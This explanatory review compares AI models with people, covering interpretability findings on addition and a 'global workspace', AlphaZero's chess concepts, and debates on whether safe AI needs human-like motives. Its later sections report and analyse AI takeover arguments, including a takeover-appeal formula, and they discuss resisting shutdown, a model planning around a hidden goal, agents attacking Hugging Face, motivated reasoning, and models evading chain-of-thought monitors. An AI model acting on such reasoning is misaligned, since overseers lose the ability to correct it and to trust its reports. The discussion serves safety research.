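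Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the answers differ. Goel and colleagues' version counts agreement only when models favour the same answer, and it accounts for the probability each model assigns to each option. They applied it to 130 language models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

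The cause is uncertain. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Errors in the answer key could contribute, because good models would give the same right answer and all be marked wrong.

When models make the same mistakes, developers can rely less on one to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A judge is also unlikely to detect an error it would have made itself.

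This is evidence that models are becoming more like each other, but it doesn't show whether they are becoming more like people. The original error-consistency score was designed to compare image-recognition networks with humans. In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported an early trend in which networks trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. Goel and colleagues' comparison of language models didn't include people. Repeating it with people's answers to the same questions would show whether models that get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer as people.

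## Do AI models solve problems by the steps people use?

Language models sometimes reach an answer through the same intermediate results as a person, but they may get from one result to the next by a method not taught in school. Addition is the best-studied example. One model added numbers correctly by an unusual method but, when asked how it did so, described the method taught in school. Researchers discovered the unusual method only by examining and changing the model's internal activity.

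### Reading a network's activity and changing it

Researchers can train a probe to predict some fact from a network's activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains the fact, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network has to classify two-digit numbers by whether they are 50 or more. Only the first digit matters, but the activity may still contain the second digit from the input, and a probe could recover it.

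Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in various languages. When the passage was in Spanish, they could read "Spanish" in the model's activity whatever task they set. They then replaced that part of the activity with the pattern for "French". The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

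To trace a whole procedure, researchers need to know which parts of the activity to change. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they built a "replacement model" that imitates part of the original with 30 million features. They could then trace which features influenced which others on the way to a particular answer.

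For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The trace also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. The replacement model only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested this explanation on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Claude therefore used the intermediate step that most people would take.

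Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are the successes. These examples show that a model can work in a certain way, but not how often it does.

### Adding by turning a dial

The clearest case of an unfamiliar method comes from networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition. A person adding 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock usually gets 14 and subtracts 12, but these networks learned to add angles.

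On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, and 60° is 2 o'clock. The network has no dial to turn, so it represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with a formula from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. In the real experiment, the numbers wrapped around at 113. The network used several rotations at different speeds because neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart on a single dial.

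Even this simple task has more than one solution. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks average the two numbers' positions on the clock face instead of adding their angles. The point halfway between 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, or 2 o'clock. The point halfway between 3 and 11 lies towards 1 o'clock, and twice 1 is also 2. This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6, because the halfway point is the centre of the clock. Small differences in a network's design could determine which method it learned. This does not refute the argument that hard tasks have few solutions, since modular addition is an easy task.

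### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models use rotations too. A research summary from IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes models that represent numbers along a helix, a corkscrew shape. Distance along the helix gives a number's rough size, while rotations with different periods give properties such as its last digit. When researchers changed a model's activity to match a different number's place on the helix, its output changed accordingly.

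On a dial with ten positions, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is 180° past a full turn. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar division of work when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Two paths run in parallel:

- An approximate path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
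- An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. People also memorise that 6 and 9 make 15, and they can estimate. But the schoolbook method gets the tens digit by carrying the 1, and the trace showed no such step.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, and learned to do addition in a separate way.

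People, too, often invent explanations for their own mental processes, as the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. In experiments on "choice blindness", for instance, people defend a choice they didn't make after the experimenter secretly swaps the options. Claude's mistaken report of how it adds therefore resembles a human failing, even though Claude doesn't add the way people do.

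Claude also uses this unfamiliar method outside explicit arithmetic problems. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active when Claude completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. Denying that Claude could add because it didn't carry the 1 would be mechanistic chauvinism.

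Models' longer calculations look more like a person's. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without written working. Inside the network, 21 appeared first, then 42, then 49, the order in which a pupil would write them. The researchers confirmed this order by altering the activity at different depths. If Opus adds as Haiku does, which nobody has established, it would take the pupil's steps but carry out each one differently. Whether a model uses the steps people use can therefore depend on how finely we divide the steps.

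### Chess learned without human games

Claude was trained on many worked sums, so the steps it shares with people could come from human text or from the problems themselves. These explanations are easier to separate in AlphaZero, because DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It became stronger than any person by playing against itself.

In a 2022 study, Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero. They took concepts such as king safety, threats and material (the total value of a side's pieces) from the hand-written rules of a conventional chess program. Using probes, they could predict many of these concepts from AlphaZero's activity, and the predictions improved as it trained. They also worked out the piece values implied by AlphaZero's assessments of positions. These settled near the values beginners learn, such as five pawns for a rook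 and nine for a queen.

Human data can't explain this resemblance, so it must come from the game. Any strong player has reason to track material, because the side with more of it usually wins. The result supports the natural abstraction hypothesis and the argument about hard tasks, at least for a small world with fixed rules that people designed. But the evidence comes mostly from probes, so the case that AlphaZero represents these concepts is stronger than the case that it relies on them.

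AlphaZero also arrived at familiar chess ideas by a different path from people. McGrath and colleagues compared how its opening moves changed during training with how human openings changed over several centuries of recorded games. Human players at first strongly preferred to move the king's pawn two squares and later varied their openings more, while AlphaZero started by trying every opening move and then narrowed its choices.

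In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess ideas that people lacked. They looked for patterns of activity that distinguished the line of play AlphaZero chose from inferior lines it had considered. They kept a pattern only if it helped another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves and was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They then tested four leading grandmasters on puzzles based on these patterns, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them again on new puzzles. All four did better the second time. The sample was small and some of the improvement could be due to practice, but the result suggests that people can learn the new concepts.

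AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its neural network's evaluations with a search through tens of thousands of positions a second, far more than a grandmaster considers. The program shares many human concepts and has some that even experts lacked, but it uses them in a procedure that no person could carry out.

### A global workspace in Claude

Language models may also resemble people in how they organise their thinking. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processes that work in parallel, mostly without our awareness. A small amount of information at any time is in a shared "workspace" that all these processes can access. We can talk about that information, hold it in mind and reason with it. For example, we need the workspace to plan a recipe, but we can keep our balance without thinking about it.

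Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude by searching for internal activity that the model could put into words. They calculated how small changes in the activity at each layer would affect the likelihood of each word, either immediately or later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. Averaging picks out patterns that generally prepare the model to say a word, whether or not it says the word in a particular text. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space.

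They used reportability to find the J-space, so it would be circular to count that property alone as a discovery. But they also tested whether the J-space does the other things a workspace should do according to the theory.

| Property | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Replace the item the model is thinking of, using only the part of the pattern inside the J-space or only the part outside it | The new item entered the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials with the inside part and 5% with the outside part |
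| Deliberate control | Ask the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "Orange" appeared in the J-space |
| Reasoning | Replace an unspoken intermediate idea in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
| Flexible use | Make the same replacement, such as China for France, in different questions | The answer changed to match in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger replacement |
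| Selectivity | Replace "Spanish" with "French" | Reports and inferences changed, but the model kept writing in Spanish |

In one reasoning question, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The result in the first row is more striking than it looks, because only about 6% or 7% of each item's pattern was inside the J-space. The result for flexible use is the weakest. Replacements worked well for countries but badly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the method may represent them poorly.

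Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text. With the heaviest suppression, Claude could still judge the mood of a passage and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then held what the workspace otherwise would.

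The theory also predicts that a workspace has structural features. The J-space operates only in the middle layers, and later parts of the network amplify its patterns far more than random ones. It also has limited capacity. When the model read a long list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six at a time, and one or two at any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache put human working memory at three or four items.

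In people, information enters the workspace suddenly, an effect called ignition. A faint image either becomes conscious or fades away. To look for a similar effect in Claude, the researchers fed it a blend of two country names in varying proportions. The early layers reflected the proportions, but from the start of the workspace onwards, the activity switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for such a test, and they still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They are sympathetic judges, since they developed the brain version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Anthropic invited their comments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

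The model differs substantially from the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers once for each token. The model can access any earlier point in the text without loss, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. The J-space consists of words or parts of words, but people can also think in images. The experiments don't address whether the model has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it.

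They suggest that learning systems converge on a workspace under the right pressures. A shared format is useful to any system that has to apply the same information to many tasks, and nobody designed Claude to have one. The workspace was already present in the base model, so post-training didn't create it. But a base model learns from human writing, which mostly records what people could put into words, and that could also favour this organisation. A system like AlphaZero would better test the two explanations, if somebody could adapt the method to read moves instead of words.

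### Thinking time

Another way to compare internal steps is to measure how many a problem takes. Andrea de Varda and colleagues tried this in a 2025 study, "The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans", by comparing how long people took to solve problems with how many tokens reasoning models wrote before answering the same ones. The seven tasks included arithmetic, logic and finding the rule behind an abstract pattern. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89. Squaring them shows that reasoning length accounted for about 12% to 79% of the variation in human times, depending on the task.

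One dull explanation is that long questions take people longer to read and also give models more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) checked for this in a task about choosing the best explanation for some facts. Question length correlated with human time at 0.669, which is high enough to be a serious problem. The standard remedy is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely tokens (T) and human time (H) are related once length (L) has been taken into account:

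r(T, H | L) = [r(T, H) − r(T, L) r(H, L)] / √[(1 − r(T, L)²)(1 − r(H, L)²)]

If tokens correlated with human time at 0.50 and with length at 0.60, the partial correlation between tokens and human time, controlling for length, would be only about 0.17. In the real data, a highly significant relationship remained for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, so length didn't fully explain the correlation for that model.

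A more important objection is that harder problems may need more work by any method. A schoolchild and a calculator program both need more steps to multiply longer numbers, even if their steps differ. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* also points out that a correlation between human and model effort doesn't establish that they share an algorithm.

People and models may also differ in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes noticing that a problem is difficult from spending longer on it, and argues that people tend to give up where models carry on. If so, models' effort should match people's least on the hardest problems. Developers can adjust how long some models think. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that doing so made no difference to how well the models' effort matched people's, though it tested only two models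 from one family.

Critics also question whether the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 gives them good reason. De Varda and colleagues reply that the text can predict the effort of human thinking without being a faithful account. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but it gives up much of the claim that the steps are alike. Still, Millière and Rathkopf cite evidence from inside models that they use their intermediate text to assemble an answer, and the suppression experiment on mathematics problems also suggests this.

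*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* suggests that the number of layers a model needs for each token may be a better measure of effort than the number of tokens. Researchers could then use this measure to compare problems whose relative difficulty depends on the method used to solve them. People generally take longer to add 36 + 59 than 31 + 58, because only the first sum involves carrying. A model that combines a rough total with an exact last digit has nothing to carry, so both sums should take it about the same effort.

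## Do an AI's motives have to be human-like for it to be safe?

An AI's motives probably don't have to be human-like for it to be safe, but strange motives make its behaviour harder to predict. Human-like motives wouldn't guarantee safety either, since people lie, seize power and fight anyone who tries to kill them. Researchers disagree mainly about how an AI will behave in situations its training didn't cover.

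A motive can be human-like in its aim, as revenge is, or in the concept behind it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the second sense in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he published in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He would call a machine's desire for paperclips human-like if the machine meant by "paperclip" what we mean, even though people don't live to make paperclips. An alien motive, in his sense, is one that human concepts don't quite capture.

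### The argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith was replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He reconstructs its central argument in three steps:

1. Anything like current training will give an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward.
2. The world that such an AI would most like is worth almost nothing to people.
3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and get what it most likes.

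If all three are true, building a superintelligence this way ends in catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first step by comparing training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave us a taste for sex and rich food instead of a wish to spread our genes. The difference mattered much less before people had condoms and ice cream. An AI could likewise behave well throughout its training and turn out to want something else once it had new options. This is a better argument than pointing to how many kinds of mind are possible, because it proposes a cause for the mismatch.

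They also argue that such an AI would want power, because if it has many complicated preferences, at least one is likely to be impossible to satisfy fully. For example, an AI with a hundred modest wishes might also want as many solved puzzles as possible, and then it would always have a use for another power station. Some people object that current AIs are strange only in extreme cases. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

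### Does catastrophe follow?

Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. But a language model learns what honesty is from human text before developers turn it into an assistant, so later training can use that concept. The model might still understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith also complains that people who worry about AI treat bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore good behaviour. Even so, he finds it plausible that the motives of AI systems are and will remain alien.

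Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI whose motives aren't human-like won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. He uses Yudkowsky's distinction between two kinds of AI. A "sovereign" AI wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, so people could safely let it run the future without being able to correct it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect motives but doesn't take over, and the word usually also means that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's values would have to be exactly right, because small errors could become enormous when a very powerful machine pursues a goal to its limit. But he doesn't think anyone should try to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, although it would then use its power for good.

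He would rather have AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power. In his framework, four things determine whether an AI takes such an opportunity: its ambition, its satisfaction with the best obedient option, its fear of failure and its inhibitions about the means. He doesn't give a formula, but a simple one would be

appeal of takeover = pG − (1 − p)L − I

Here p is the chance of success, G is how much the AI prefers a successful takeover to obeying, L is how much it minds a failed attempt, and I is its aversion to the actions involved. Suppose G is 10, L is 5 and I is 3. With a 20% chance of success, the appeal of trying is 2 − 4 − 3 = −5, so the AI obeys. With a 99% chance, it is 9.9 − 0.05 − 3 = 6.85, so the AI attempts a takeover.

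The point about unsatisfiable preferences shows only that G is above zero. For an attempted takeover to follow, p must also be close to 1 and I must be small. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares take this for granted. He rejects it, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will do much of the research on making later ones safe.

The inhibitions he has in mind apply to actions rather than outcomes. An honest person may refuse to lie now even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later, because they aren't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number they tell. An AI with a similar attitude to resisting shutdown would refuse to resist.

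Such an inhibition might work even if the concept behind it differed slightly from ours. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. He compares the second AI to an image classifier. Its concept of a cat isn't quite ours, since it can misclassify doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person, but it can still recognise cats in unfamiliar photographs. Drawing the most cat-like picture possible would probably require a closer match to our concept. Carlsmith thinks refusing to seize power is more like recognising cats, while running the future is more like drawing that picture.

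How much this helps depends on where the two concepts differ. The difference is harmless if it only concerns jokes, but if schmonesty allows misleading statements that are literally true, an AI could deceive people without violating it. An AI that searches hard for ways to reach a goal is likely to find this loophole, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". Carlsmith's example assumes that the honest AI doesn't look for loopholes, which is the hardest part to achieve. He acknowledges that the problem is real and would arise even if the AI's concept of honesty exactly matched ours.

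Setting the strength of the inhibition, I, is also difficult. If I is too small, a large enough G outweighs it. If I is infinite, the AI may focus entirely on avoiding the slightest chance that something it says counts as a lie, and be useless for anything else.

A reader commenting on the essay has a more basic objection, that the comparison with classifiers is misleading. The reader argues that an AI that cares only about reward would behave well while people could control it and stop once it was clever enough to escape, so we could learn nothing from its good behaviour until then. The reader also thinks people follow norms because they care about approval and their self-image, whereas training aimed at completing tasks would give an AI at most a superficial set of rules.

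The objection is correct about an AI that is biding its time, and Carlsmith says he is very worried about that possibility. But the more completely good behaviour fits the pessimistic view, the harder it is to test that view before a disaster. He also points out that the AI misbehaviour known when he wrote mostly served aims people could recognise, such as finishing the task or staying in operation. No model had written in its reasoning that it was an alien and should therefore take over.

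Carlsmith still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to restrain machines smarter than people, and he wants to use earlier AIs to find an alternative.

### Goals and values

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, makes a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process from ours, so nobody can assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as people do. It might still do so, because different processes can produce similar results. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess very differently from any human player and still arrived at the usual values for the pieces. But the difference in origin means that anyone who expects a resemblance needs evidence for it.

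Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal that people set, which includes knowing whose instructions take priority and working out what they meant. Value alignment is whether it holds high-level principles and extends them sensibly to unfamiliar, unclear or hostile situations. If a hospital tells an AI to cut costs, a goal-aligned AI will look for savings, and if it is also value-aligned, it won't cancel the night nurses even if nobody thought to forbid that.

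The two overlap, as he says, because understanding a goal often requires understanding the values behind it. But he considers value alignment more important in the long term, and he wants it to hold whether or not an AI believes anyone is supervising it.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train for alignment. One is to include it in reinforcement learning, where a grader, usually another AI, compares a model's actions with a written set of principles and rewards the actions that fit them. This can work very well in the average case, but it can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. His example is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of bounds and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

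The other way is to use what a model learned from human text, either by writing special training material or by steering the model towards the well-behaved characters it already knows. Pachocki worries that later training can undo this. If developers take a model with good principles and train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn motivated reasoning, bending its principles until they permit whatever achieves the objective. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model, which he doesn't name.

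### The Assistant as a character

Pachocki's example of steering a model towards good characters is a theory from Anthropic. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it has to predict text about them. In one of their examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows. Post-training then selects one character, "the Assistant", and refines it. On this view, people who use Claude are talking to something like a character in a story the network generates.

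This would justify describing the Assistant in human psychological terms without claiming that the network has a human psychology. Readers can say that Hamlet hesitates without saying anything about Shakespeare's state of mind. If the network predicts what a character with certain beliefs and preferences would do, knowing those beliefs and preferences helps us predict what the network will write. Researchers would still need the causal evidence that Gupta and colleagues ask for before claiming that a model intended to deceive someone, but they would know what to look for.

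The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment. It seems odd that training a model to write insecure code should make it talk about harming people. Marks and colleagues suggest that each training example also tells the model what sort of character the Assistant is. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(example | character) × P(character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the Assistant being competent and well-meaning, 9% to it being careless, and 1% to it being malicious. Suppose these characters would put a security flaw in someone's code unprompted 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one example of flawed code, the probabilities become about 9%, 43% and 48%. The malicious character is now the most likely, and it would behave badly in other ways too.

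The theory also explains why a remedy called inoculation prompting works. Researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for it, and the models did not become broadly misaligned. In the example, all three characters might be about equally likely to write insecure code on request, so training would hardly change the probabilities. If training only strengthened whatever behaviour it rewarded, the wording of the request shouldn't have made so much difference.

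Studies of networks' internal activity also support this. Miles Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger when training made the model misaligned. The pattern was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it increased bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced such behaviour. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

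Some of the characters are not human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think this came from stories about dangerous AI, since post-training is unlikely to have rewarded it. They recommend adding stories about well-behaved AI to the training text, citing an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which more descriptions of good AI behaviour in that text made the finished assistant behave better, and more descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse.

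Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less like ordinary participants in experiments. That isn't a serious problem for this theory, because the Assistant is one unusually knowledgeable and obliging character, and there's no reason to expect it to choose between gambles the way an average person does.

### What the character may leave out

Some of the evidence for the theory may be easier to find than the evidence against it because, as Marks and colleagues warn, the patterns a network keeps from its base model may also be the easiest for researchers to interpret. They also suggest that mistakes no person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, may come from the limits of the network. In the same way, a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C will write characters who think so too. This explanation is reasonable, but if researchers can attribute every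 unhuman act to the network's limits, no behaviour can count as evidence against the theory.

For safety, it matters more whether anything besides the character has goals. Marks and colleagues consider several possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and acts out the Assistant when that serves those goals.

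An intermediate possibility is the "router", a simple mechanism that chooses among characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies. Or it might switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know because his knowledge ends in 2020. Users would be misled either way, but a search for a lying character would find nothing wrong with Bob.

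One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a probability problem, which Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model was usually close to even. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may be leaking into the other characters the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles which explanation is right.

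### Can training corrupt a good character?

Pachocki's objection would matter even if the theory described current models well. A character that post-training selects for its good principles may not keep them through long training on difficult tasks. Marks and colleagues accept part of this. Reinforcement learning can turn random networks into skilled game-playing agents without any human characters to draw on, so they expect that using much more of it would create more opportunities for goals that belong to no character. They add that the theory did not seem to become less useful in 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. A commenter on the forum version, *The persona selection model*, points to the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning has a significant effect as it overtakes training on text.

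But people also engage in motivated reasoning. A salesperson with an impossible target may decide that a misleading promise isn't really a lie. If training repeatedly rewards such excuses, the persona theory predicts that the Assistant will become a character who makes them. Pachocki's example therefore reveals a weakness in relying on good characters for safety, but it doesn't show that the resulting motives aren't human.

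A faithful imitation of a person would have its own dangers. Marks and colleagues suggest that an Assistant that believes people have mistreated it might act out of resentment and sabotage its developer. They would like it to be comfortable with being switched off or modified. That trait is uncommon in humans, so on this point a safe AI's motives should be less human-like.

### Building human motives in

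Some writers want to make AI much more human-like. Jilk's *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* proposes an AGI that works like a brain throughout and grows up in a caring environment, much as a child does. He reasons that people have thousands of years of experience with children's moral development and none with an alien machine's. He also thinks that such an AGI would see itself as part of human culture.

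Jilk doesn't expect to control the AI. He says we can't know its eventual goals, just as we can't know what our children will want as adults, and he hopes it will take charge of nuclear weapons and exert some control over human institutions. In Carlsmith's terms, such an AI would be much closer to a sovereign than to a corrigible AI. Jilk is therefore proposing human-like motives for the role in which Carlsmith thinks there is the least room for small errors.

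How an upbringing turns out also depends on the child's innate traits. Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, comments under Jilk's essay that someone would first have to understand human social instincts well enough to write them into the AGI's source code. He thinks these instincts involve circuits in the hypothalamus and chemical receptors in the striatum, both deep in the brain, but considers how they work an open problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he argues that the problem is worth solving because, if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably are too. But those AGIs would need good social motives, and nobody knows what code would produce them.

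Another commenter under Jilk's essay objects that an AI with a nearly human mind might still be unsafe. Such a mind could be paranoid and produce conspiracy theories millions of times faster than any person. Human societies cope with paranoid people because there are plenty of others to stop them, but there may not be enough others to stop a single powerful machine.

Seth Herd no longer agrees with the conclusions of the fairly optimistic paper he wrote with Jilk in 2017. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he argues that people have innate mechanisms that create and preserve their concern for others, and that no AI so far has them. He doubts that training an AI to act well or to understand ethics can replace these mechanisms. He adds in the comments that even people who have them behave badly outside the societies that keep them in check.

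Herd still tentatively favours more human-like AI agents, mainly because of how the public might react to them. People already know that a competent, determined person can be deceptive and dangerous, so they may be quicker to worry about a machine that reminds them of one. A commenter replies that some users have fallen in love with their chatbots, and that more human-like agents could make people less wary.

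Byrnes and Herd's point is a serious challenge to the persona approach as well as to Jilk's. A language model learns from text by people who have social instincts, but it doesn't acquire those instincts. It is uncertain whether a well-written character can substitute for them, particularly in situations where no such character has appeared before. The persona approach has one practical advantage over Jilk's because researchers can test it on existing models, while the AGI Jilk describes doesn't exist.

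According to the forum post that defines likeness by the shared generators of human ability, neither a human-like nor an alien AGI would be reassuring. If an AGI shares those generators, developers could quickly make it far more capable, for instance by copying one mind's best insights into ten thousand others. If it doesn't, people will struggle to understand it. We understand why someone wants a coffee cup partly because a coffee cup plays much the same part in our own lives, but we couldn't understand a mind this way if its thoughts had no counterpart in ours. Observing its behaviour would help only until it started to apply its abilities in new ways.

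The post explains persuasively why alien minds are hard to understand, but it doesn't prove that they can't be safe. Even by its own account, shared constraints such as law or negotiation might make a strange mind's behaviour predictable. The part about human-like minds is mostly about how fast they could improve, not whether their motives would be good.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

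The views predict different things, at least in part.

| Observation | View it would support |
|---|---|
| An AI schemes for a long-term goal unconnected with its instructions, its task or any familiar story | Yudkowsky and Soares |
| AIs with clearly unhuman concepts still refuse to seize power in situations unlike their training | Carlsmith |
| After much more reinforcement learning, patterns for human traits still predict when a model will misbehave | Marks and colleagues |
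| The harder developers train a model on difficult tasks, the more often it argues its way around its principles | Pachocki |

The last two could both be true, because a model might bend its principles the way a dishonest character would. To tell them apart, researchers could train copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and examine each copy's internal activity when it breaks a rule. If patterns for dishonesty or ambition are active every time, the character is probably responsible. If the rule-breaking increases while those patterns stay inactive, something else is producing it.

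Carlsmith recommends a lot of this kind of work, in which researchers train an AI on one set of situations and test it on another. He points out that simple tests, such as offering early humans contraception, would have shown that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake, but evolution included no such tests.

Such tests are much less informative if an AI recognises them and deliberately behaves well. OpenAI has mainly checked for this by reading models' chains of thought. It avoids rewarding or penalising what they contain, so that training gives a model no direct reason to hide a bad motive there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing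 it out. He hopes to make up for some of the loss with monitors that read a network's internal activity.

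## Should AI built to serve people think or act like a person?

AI built to serve people usually doesn't need to think like a person, and it is often more useful when it does things people can't. But some human-like traits help, and a few uses, such as training doctors on simulated patients, depend on them.

Whether AI should act like a person is a separate question from whether it should think like one. Developers can add or remove human-like traits, such as a name, a voice or a habit of saying "I", without changing a system's representations or internal steps.

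### Keeping people in control

Shneiderman's case for human-centred AI is mostly about control. Engineers have long used a ten-level scale of automation, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so on this scale more automation always means less human control. In a 2020 paper from the University of Maryland HCIL, Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both.

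| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Lift, camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap | Airbag, pacemaker |

A modern camera sets focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph and when. An airbag has to act before anyone can intervene, so people control it beforehand, through design and testing. A piano that played itself would defeat the purpose for someone who wants to learn to play.

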